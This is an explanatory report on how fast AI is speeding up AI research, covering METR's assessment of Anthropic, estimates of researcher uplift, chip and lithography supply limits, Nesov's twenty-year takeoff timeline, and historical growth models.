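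How AI agents are organised can matter as much as how many there are. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave 23 very hard mathematics problems to the same model under different arrangements. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a system that worked in phases, exploring alternatives and having a team check promising answers, solved 78%. Coordination can also take little computation. The coordinator in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) used about half a per cent or less of the system's tokens (the units of text that a model processes). But with the total number of tokens fixed, the best number of workers was one, three or seven, depending on the task.

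Communication between agents also helps only under some conditions. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, found that a group of agents sharing their discoveries did as well as four times as many agents working independently on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems. The advantage grew with the size of the group. But independent agents could do better when compute was short or progress was hard to measure, and both conditions are common in frontier AI research.

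The largest teams of AI agents have produced impressive results, but it is unclear how much their size contributed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. However, OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent, and people chose which version of it each group worked on and passed insights between groups. *Avalon-M1* also reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks in teams of up to 100, and that scores kept rising with team size, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

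In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) concludes from such results that extra agents mostly add speed and help much less with solving harder problems. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives this some support. It describes a twelve-week study in which the agents checked results reliably when they could run the code but produced few new ideas. However, Naam's charts extend curves from small teams to a billion agents, and organising the agents better could change those curves. Lattimer and colleagues more than doubled the success rate without changing the model.

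That is good evidence that parallelization technology can improve quickly, at least from a low starting point. Which of Trammell's cases applies depends on whether it can keep improving as fast as the number of AI researchers grows. Nobody has measured that across successive generations of models.

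## How much is AI speeding up AI research at the laboratories now?

The most detailed outside evidence about the current pace is about one company, Anthropic. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on these tracks broader real-world ability.

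### What METR saw and what it could publish

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave more access than METR had expected but could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

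Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

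Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* for the Associated Press, report that METR is funded by donations and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR also disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR could also lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

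### How firm is the doubling?

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The last column of the table converts each result into the number of months of progress, at the earlier pace, that would fit into one year.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Earlier progress per year |
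|---|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 times | 23 months |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 months |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 months |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 24 months |

METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The spread across analysis choices matters more than the confidence interval because it includes 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration.

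The 1.4 is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.4 the better estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing its models with theirs could hide some of its progress. The best models also score increasingly close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes recent differences harder to measure.

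Adding recent internal models to the public ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. That reading is much harder to defend once the internal models are included.

Anthropic had reached a similar number on its own. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Both estimates rely on Anthropic's data, so their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent estimates would.

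The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

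### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace would be about 1.2 without it. If the pace has risen to 1.4, the lower estimate, AI would add about a third to the earlier pace.

METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, but two of METR's supporting findings are public. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative cause. It also thinks that other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025, so the 80% figure describes the present better than the whole year.

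People still do the most important work. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the main parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". If the 80% figure is right, AI has greatly sped up progress by assisting researchers, well before replacing them.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

The pace of progress could double only if researchers worked much more than twice as fast. *Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. An uplift of 4 means that a company would do equally well if it lost all AI assistance but its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour. That speedup would apply to meetings, reading and thinking as well as writing code.

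Ajeya Cotra estimates that the uplift at Anthropic is now about 10. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps.

The first converts overall progress into software progress. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, and compute is still growing at about its old rate, so software must account for all of the acceleration. If each used to contribute half of progress, doubling the overall rate from 1 to 2 means raising software's contribution from 0.5 to 1.5, so software progress must be three times as fast. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates that software progress is 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

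Next, Cotra converts the speed-up in software progress into the increase in labour it would require. Research also needs compute for experiments, and Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and compute matter equally. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so speeding it up 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows at about the same rate as before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace. To account for several months of this, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, but accepts that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

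A simplified calculation, not Cotra's own, shows how sensitive the answer is to the length of those months. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, that the returns to research are 1, that software now improves 2.5 times as fast, and that staff and experiment compute keep growing as before.

| Months of AI-driven acceleration so far | Labour uplift needed to maintain the pace |
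|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 12 | 170 |

Nobody at Anthropic reports an uplift of 170. If AI drove the faster pace for the whole year, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The returns to research could be higher than 1, which would be good evidence for a future explosion. Experiment compute could have grown faster than before, which would mean that AI explains less of the faster pace. Or AI could have started contributing heavily only a few months ago, which would fit METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025.

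Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the roughly 12 that Anthropic staff informally report. Such reports deserve some caution. When staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that an uplift of 4 was very unlikely, and guessed about 1.55 instead. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave the company's staff survey little weight because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

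Controlled trials would normally give a more reliable measure of the speed-up, but they are getting harder to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that many software developers now refuse to join its trials because they don't want to work without AI. This probably biases the measured speed-up downwards, since the developers who benefit most from AI are the most likely to refuse. Developers who run several AI agents at once also can't reliably report how long they spent on each task.

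### Did research compute do half the work?

Karthik Tadepalli objects to the 80% figure because some of the speed-up could come from extra chips. If AI lets each researcher produce more ideas worth testing, chips for experiments become more valuable, and a sensible laboratory would buy more of them. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments use a separate share of the compute.

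Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With compute fixed, a fourfold labour uplift makes software progress 2.1 times as fast. If research compute also quadruples, progress becomes 4 times as fast. On a log scale, labour contributes 55% of this joint gain and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

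The objection also affects Cotra's estimate. If research compute grows in proportion to the uplift, a 2.5-fold speed-up of software requires an uplift of only 2.5, not the 6 in the first row of the table. That would be far easier to reconcile with the cautious estimates from earlier in the year.

However, Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what Anthropic had reason to do, and the published evidence doesn't show how much of that growth took place. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic stopped that part of the work before METR had reached a conclusion. Even that split might not have shown how much compute researchers used for experiments on new algorithms.

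The result also depends on the price of chips. A laboratory would match a fourfold uplift with four times the compute only if each additional chip cost the same as the last. In practice it may have to take chips away from training or from paying customers. If every doubling of research compute doubled the cost of the next chip, the laboratory would buy less compute, and AI's share of the acceleration under the same formula would be about 62%. Tadepalli makes a strong case that compute caused a good part of the acceleration, but whether AI's share is above or below half depends on numbers that outsiders don't have.

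AI could also be credited with both parts, since Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra chips without it. But Tadepalli's way of counting is better for judging whether acceleration is self-sustaining, because self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without growth in computing power. Tadepalli also concludes from this count that limits on research compute would slow progress more than METR's 80% suggests.

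### What the laboratories measure themselves

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose more steeply in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value.

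In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), METR's Thomas Kwa tries to convert this figure into labour uplift. His method also uses a Cobb-Douglas function, with code and all other research work as the inputs. If coding takes a share β of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as productive, the uplift is 8^β. This is 2 if coding takes a third of the researcher's time and 2.8 if it takes half.

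The eightfold rise in code suggests that people can do useful work with much more code per idea, unless a lot of it is waste. If coding took half of a researcher's time, and the other half went to work such as planning that every line needed in a fixed amount, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give individual researchers an uplift above 2, but others at METR disagree. The extra code may be much less useful than the old code. For example, engineers might use it to test eight times as many ideas but find good ones only slightly more often.

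In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes a more direct measure, the share of its research that AI performs. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data on AI's role in research and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, so by this measure people were still leading it in late 2026.

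The share of OpenAI's research compute going to AI coding has risen a hundredfold, which shows how quickly its staff have taken up the technology. OpenAI has also reported a research result. Its announcement of GPT-5.6, quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), says the model launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small helper model that drafts text for a larger one to check. This raised the efficiency of producing text by more than 15%. That is a real contribution to research, but one example can't establish how often such savings occur or whether people would have found this one a month later.

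AI usage can be a misleading measure of research progress. It could rise a hundredfold with little effect on progress if agents spent most of their time on low-value experiments, and progress could double with little change in usage if a better model made better choices. Revenue can mislead too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts growth in the combined revenue of leading AI companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, without either company having to grow faster than before.

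### Have public discoveries sped up?

Public discoveries offer a check that doesn't depend on company data. For the August study, METR used AI agents to collect and analyse records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change in pace around January 2026. METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

Security shows by far the clearest change. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities, or security flaws, that four projects disclosed.

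| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | With signs of AI involvement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

These counts can overstate the gain. The more serious categories generally grew less, and so did the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. One database recorded 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Attackers sometimes take months or years to exploit a vulnerability, so the gap may narrow.

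In mathematics, monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743. METR judged that discovery had probably sped up, but that lists of famous open problems gave only weak evidence of this. AI had helped solve three of the listed problems in 2026, but these problems are solved so rarely that METR considered two of the lists too sparse to show a trend.

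The optimisation results matter most for AI research, because improving an algorithm against a fixed measure is much like making training cheaper. None of METR's seven series showed a clear acceleration. In the public contest to train NanoGPT as fast as possible, AI was credited with five contributions, which together made up a fairly small share of the progress. An AI system set the latest accepted record for training an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, cutting the time by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, with almost no help from AI.

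METR calls this somewhat of a puzzle, given how well AI has done on individual optimisation problems. One possible explanation is that companies have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws and much less on public contests. Another is that a laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train models has a strong reason to keep it secret. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier language models, so outsiders who compete to train NanoGPT may have weaker help than Anthropic's own staff.

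The public record could be flat even if the pace at Anthropic has doubled, because the company may be keeping discoveries secret. Secrecy also makes the claim of a doubling harder to check, because outsiders can't count the private discoveries that would support it. In addition, the study ended in August, and Anthropic's internal models have improved since then.

### Could the speed-up be a one-off?

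AI progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that method, and a comparable advance in late 2025 could have produced some of the rise that METR measured.

The speedup from a one-off gain in research effort should also fade. The earlier calculation assumed that efficiency used to triple every year and that the returns to research are 1. On those assumptions, if AI raised research effort 2.5-fold overnight and then never improved, software progress would at first be 2.5 times as fast as before. It would be about 1.5 times as fast after six months and 1.25 times after a year, because the remaining improvements would be harder to find. If progress stayed twice as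 fast for several years, that would therefore be good evidence that research effort was still growing faster than it used to. One year of benchmark scores is too short a period to show whether the speedup is fading.

The average pace over a year also doesn't show whether the pace is still rising. A laboratory that worked at a steady 2 times its earlier pace for a year would make two years' worth of earlier progress, and so would one that sped up from 1.4 to 2.75 times its earlier pace. If both trends continued, the steady laboratory would make another two years' worth in the next year and the accelerating one nearly four. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

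Cotra's estimate doesn't clearly put Anthropic past the threshold where acceleration sustains itself, either. The threshold is a gain of roughly 15% in research effort for each point on the capabilities index, and a fourfold uplift spread over 16 points came to only 9%. A tenfold uplift over the same 16 points would raise labour by about 15% per point. But Cotra assumes that labour and compute are equally important, so ten times the labour makes research effort only 3.2 times as large, a gain of about 7.5% per point. The latest points may have raised research effort by much more than this average, so Anthropic could still be near the threshold or past it.

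Anthropic's spending on compute also rose sharply each year throughout the period METR studied. A doubling while spending was rising can show that AI has become a major input to research, but not that AI could sustain the acceleration if the supply of chips and staff were fixed.

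## Why might self-sustaining progress come decades after automated research?

Anthropic's pace doubled while its supply of chips was growing rapidly. If that growth slows before AI can sustain its own acceleration, AI could do nearly all the research for years without causing an intelligence explosion. Vladimir Nesov gives the fullest version of this argument in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, an essay he posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. His earlier post, *Slowdown After 2028*, argued that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050, mostly because investors couldn't fund the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. The new essay puts more weight on a shortage of the machines that print chips.

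The long wait is an upper estimate that assumes nobody finds a much better way for AI to learn. Nesov gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032 because this assumption could fail in two ways. Larger models might have abilities that nobody can foresee from smaller ones, and the AI systems of 2028–2032 might find easy improvements that people have missed. If neither happens, Nesov expects progress to depend on human ingenuity until the supply of computing power grows enormously.

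### Fast reasoning, slow learning

In Nesov's scenario, an AI system automates model-building by finding tasks that the current model does badly, writing practice tasks with automatic scoring, and training the next model on them. Such systems would generate text 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person. But they would still need weeks or months to acquire a deep new skill, because most of that time is spent waiting for training runs to finish on the available chips.

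Inventions build on each other, and an inventor usually goes one step beyond what people already understand. A very clever model might take a longer step than a person could, but it would then have to learn what it had discovered before taking the next one.

Suppose a breakthrough requires 20 discoveries in a row, and a model needs one day to make each discovery and 60 days of training to absorb it. The sequence would take 1,220 days, or more than three years. Making the model think ten times as fast would save only 18 days, while letting it absorb each discovery in a day would shorten the sequence to 40 days.

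Smaller models would train faster, but Nesov thinks that today's largest models are probably not quite capable enough to automate model-building, and that the ones that succeed will be bigger. Chips that generate text faster don't help much either, since training still needs the same number of operations. Nesov therefore considers a thousandfold increase in compute. Nesov estimates that the largest model of 2031 will take 2 × 10^29 operations to pretrain, on chips that draw 10 gigawatts. A thousand times as many of those chips would draw 10 terawatts, roughly three times the world's average electricity consumption today.

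### The route to a thousand times more compute

Human industry couldn't build that much quickly, so Nesov's timeline relies on robots that build more robots.

| Stage | Time needed | Nesov's dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates model-building | Starting point | 2028–2032 |
| AI makes robots useful for most kinds of work | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 |
| Robot-run industry can build as much compute as human industry | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 |
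| Robot-run industry doubles every year until it can build 1,000 times as much | 10 years | 2044–2050 |

The arithmetic is correct. Ten doublings multiply capacity by 1,024, and the stages add up to 15–18 years, which would end in 2043–2050. The title rounds this up to "twenty years".

Nesov expects a tenfold speed-up in research by 2038–2043 and a hundredfold one by 2042–2047. By the end, models would improve a thousand times as fast, so 500 years of research would take six months. Nesov thinks the missing breakthrough would probably arrive by 2040–2045, after which AI progress could keep accelerating on the chips already available.

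The end date depends heavily on the assumed one-year doubling time. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites Epoch AI modelling in which general-purpose robots that cost less than $10,000 make the economy grow by 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles every 2.6 years and a thousandfold increase takes 26 years, which would move the last date in the table to 2060–2065. The industries that make robots and chips could grow much faster than the whole economy, but they would have to do so for a decade to meet Nesov's dates.

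It is also doubtful that more compute would bring a matching increase in speed. If a training run takes 90 days, a thousandfold speed-up would cut it to about two hours. Extra chips can't achieve that if the run consists of many steps that must happen in order. A laboratory could instead do a thousand 90-day runs at once, which would let it try far more ideas but wouldn't help much with a sequence of discoveries that each depend on the last. Nesov's argument for a long wait relies on such sequences, so extra compute may shorten the wait less than the essay assumes. Takeoff could then come later than Nesov's supposed latest date.

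### Could AI learn while people use it?

Self-sustaining progress would probably come sooner if models could learn deep skills during ordinary use, which researchers call continual learning. This would require updating a model's parameters as it works without damaging what it has already learned. Nesov points out that the problem is very old and thinks it could plausibly remain unsolved for another 15 years.

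Today's systems still learn the way Nesov describes. A-Evolve-Training needed several weeks for four rounds of training, and the Darwin Gödel Machine avoided that wait only by leaving its model unchanged. Written notes and better tools let a model use a discovery immediately. Nobody knows how far a model could get with them before it had to learn the underlying skill.

Several replies to the essay argue that 15 years is too long. One commenter says that going until 2040–2050 without a substantial new invention would be the longest gap between major technological advances since the invention of flight. Nesov answers that such a gap is "not too unlikely", and that people took more than 60 years to invent the transformer. Another commenter objects that transformers would have been useless on early computers even if someone had thought of them. This weakens the transformer example as evidence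 that ideas come slowly, but it also suggests that the next breakthrough might have to wait for more compute.

A third commenter observes that people learn from about a thousand to a million times less data than AI does, and expects any method that closes this gap to produce at least a mild superintelligence. Nesov doesn't think data is the obstacle, because a model can write its own practice tasks after seeing one example of something it does badly. In Nesov's view, the obstacle is that repeatedly updating a model on such tasks while it is in use would gradually ruin it.

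AI might also find the solution itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to score well on benchmarks could discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and updates a model during use. AI already does well at research that a computer can score. Researchers can at least partly score continual learning by testing whether a model has gained a new skill and kept its old ones, so I expect AI to be more useful on this problem than in most open-ended research.

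Nesov's comparison with people also seems too pessimistic. A student takes years to master a field, and every new student has to start from the beginning. If a model needs three months to absorb a discovery, all of its copies then have it. People have the advantage of learning a little every day, but three-month cycles could still build up knowledge much faster than universities do.

### Could better software replace the extra hardware?

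The essay's thousandfold increase comes entirely from hardware, but a laboratory could also speed up its cycles by training models more efficiently. One commenter quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who reports that the AI company Magic has trained a model as good as the best openly available base models, using half the compute that GPT-3 took in 2020. Patel also suggests training AI to predict whether an improvement found in a model with 100 million parameters will still work at 10 billion, which would teach it some of the judgement that research requires.

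Nesov replies that better judgement won't help if models can absorb the results only as fast as new models are built. But greater efficiency can speed up model-building, because each cycle then needs less compute. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain would take at different rates.

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Years to reach 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | High estimate of algorithmic progress | 3 |
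| 3.3-fold | Recent growth in the world's AI computing power | 5.8 |
| 3-fold | Lower estimate of algorithmic progress | 6.3 |
| 2-fold | Nesov's robot-run industry | 10 |
| 1.3-fold | An economy with cheap robots | 26 |

If algorithms kept improving at even the lower rate, software would provide the thousandfold gain well before the robots did. The long wait therefore requires algorithmic progress to slow sharply along with compute growth. One commenter defends this assumption by arguing that more than 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scaling up compute. Some innovations do help only at large scale, but Magic's result and Anthropic's modest training runs are hard to reconcile with a figure as high as 90%.

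### Is growth in computing power about to slow?

The evidence for a slowdown in hardware is much stronger. AI chips have taken a growing share of the world's most advanced chip production, and that share can't exceed 100%. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* estimates that AI takes just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. That increase alone allows about 43% more AI chips. Taking the rest would add only another 16%.

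Further growth requires new factories and more lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light and come from the Dutch company ASML. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), ASML plans to raise production capacity for its main advanced machines by 30% in 2027 and is looking for ways to add more than another 30% in 2028. It still expects to fall short of demand in both years.

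A 30% rise is far below the 3.3-fold yearly growth in AI computing power, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. ASML's capacity determines how many machines it can add each year, and chipmakers can also upgrade the machines they have. A commenter on Nesov's essay expects faster chips to make up part of the difference. Nesov replies that transistors no longer shrink much and that newer processes need more lithography time per wafer.

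TSMC is also expanding much faster than it used to. Its capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). It now has nearly 25 construction projects under way and plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). But one newly announced 3-nanometre factory won't start mass production until the first half of 2028, and TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

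Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists advanced packaging, which joins chips together, and high-bandwidth memory as limits alongside lithography. Both have been scarce since 2023, so more lithography machines alone wouldn't be enough.

Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI estimates the delay between planning an investment in compute and using it.

| What the laboratory has to do | Investment in compute | Delay |
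|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in spending on compute adds about a year to the wait for returns. Epoch AI expects investors to check the returns from one round before they pay for the next, so longer waits slow the growth of spending. OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute at the time of the analysis. Epoch AI estimated that the longer waits would delay OpenAI's reaching a trillion dollars' worth from 2030 to about 2035.

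Investors may be less cautious than that. Some of ASML's customers have already asked about placing orders for 2029 and 2030, long before they can know how the current round will pay off. Construction can also go faster. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. A marked slowdown by the early 2030s still looks likely, because lithography machines and factories take time to build however much investors spend. But if growth slowed from 3.3-fold to twofold a year, the total would still increase a thousandfold in ten years, without any robots. Nesov's timeline holds only if growth falls well below twofold a year.

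### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops in AI progress. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, and the main delay is training, which takes about three months. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, but it takes many months to get new designs into factories and then large numbers of the chips into data centres. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, and each new factory takes years to build.

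Forethought expects AI to take over the chip loops more gradually than software, because chip design involves more varied tasks and has less public data to learn from, and chip production is mostly physical. But a large jump in software could produce AI capable of starting both chip loops very suddenly.

Better chip design could shorten Nesov's timeline considerably. Forethought reports that experts thought an AI designer working 100 times as fast as people might raise computing power per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times in a year. A "perfect" design might raise it by 10 to 100 times or more. With a hundredfold gain, robots would need to provide only a tenfold increase, which takes a little over three doublings instead of ten. But some of the gain per dollar might come from cheaper chips, which wouldn't help if the shortage was of lithography machines.

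The chip production loop has an advantage over software because it doesn't depend on new ideas. With twice as many factories, machines and workers, an economy can produce about twice as much. Today it can't double its workforce at will, but with capable robots it could. As 80,000 Hours explains, this alone gives fast growth at a steady rate. Growth accelerates if the additional AI systems and robots also improve technology.

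These economic loops can add to a software loop that is too weak by itself. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself when the strengths of the software and economic loops add up to more than 1. Their figures for Anthropic, a 9% research gain per index point against a threshold of 15%, put the software loop at about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply more than 0.4. Their strength depends on how much a more capable AI raises spending on chips and data, and on how much that spending improves AI. Such acceleration is self-sustaining in a looser sense, because it relies on growing computing power, although AI itself causes that growth.

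Evidence for this loop is stronger within AI companies than in the wider economy. 80,000 Hours reports that the companies' computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, although outside investors still pay for much of their spending. In the wider economy, Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Local opposition can also slow the loop, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

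Progress could still be much faster than Nesov expects if several feedback loops run together. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in their model becomes infinite within six years. This is an extreme mathematical result, but it shows how much the order of events matters. Nesov's stages happen one after another, whereas software, other technologies and investment all strengthen each other from the start of the simulation.

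### How soon could robots take over production?

Robots are the least tested part of Nesov's timeline. One commenter expects mass production of robots to begin before they are profitable, because data centres have shown that investors and governments will spend heavily on a technology they consider strategic. Nesov replies that data centres existed before ChatGPT, but construction reached its present scale only some years after AI had proved its commercial value.

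Existing factories could shorten the delay by making robots. 80,000 Hours notes that American car factories switched to making military aircraft during the Second World War, and estimates that today's car industry, which makes about 90 million cars a year, could produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. But the robots would still need enough skill to build chip factories and lithography machines.

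A commenter puts the robot industry's revenue at about $50 billion, after fivefold growth in 20 years, or roughly 8% a year. Nesov expects it to match the car industry's $2–3 trillion by 2034–2039. Reaching $2.5 trillion would take growth of about 63% a year if it happened by 2034, or 35% if by 2039. Current sales of humanoid robots aren't yet evidence that businesses want them on that scale. About 85% of sales are in China, where three-quarters of demand comes from education and research, including state-backed centres that sell training data back to the manufacturers.

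## What do past accelerations of technology show?

Nesov's robot-run industry would have to double every year for a decade, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. But the world economy's growth has sped up enormously before, and some researchers think AI could speed it up again. Sceptics point to fields such as chip-making, which has needed ever more researchers to keep progress steady.

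### Growth since the Stone Age

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divides economic history into three periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last. He fitted them to estimates of world output since two million BC.

| Period | Time for output to double | Began to dominate | Growth it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 480-fold |
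| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 590-fold |

The date for industry is so late because the change from farming is very gradual in the model. Output grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

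As a test, Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900. The estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed, to 6.4 years, but the estimated date when industry would take over moved from 2020 to 2060. Hanson concluded that the method is better at estimating how fast growth will be in a new period than when that period will arrive.

Each new kind of growth also began long before it dominated. Farming populations grew for several thousand years before farming changed the growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson tentatively links the industrial period to science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. In Hanson's illustration of a future change, six years pass between the first noticeable effect and growth greater than that of the previous two million years. Six years is short by historical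 standards but very long compared with a doubling time of two weeks.

Other researchers see one continuous acceleration instead of separate periods. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so the population grows faster as it gets larger. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. The most populous, Eurasia and Africa, developed the most advanced technology, while tiny Tasmania had some of the simplest.

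Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies a similar idea to world output:

growth rate = s · y^B

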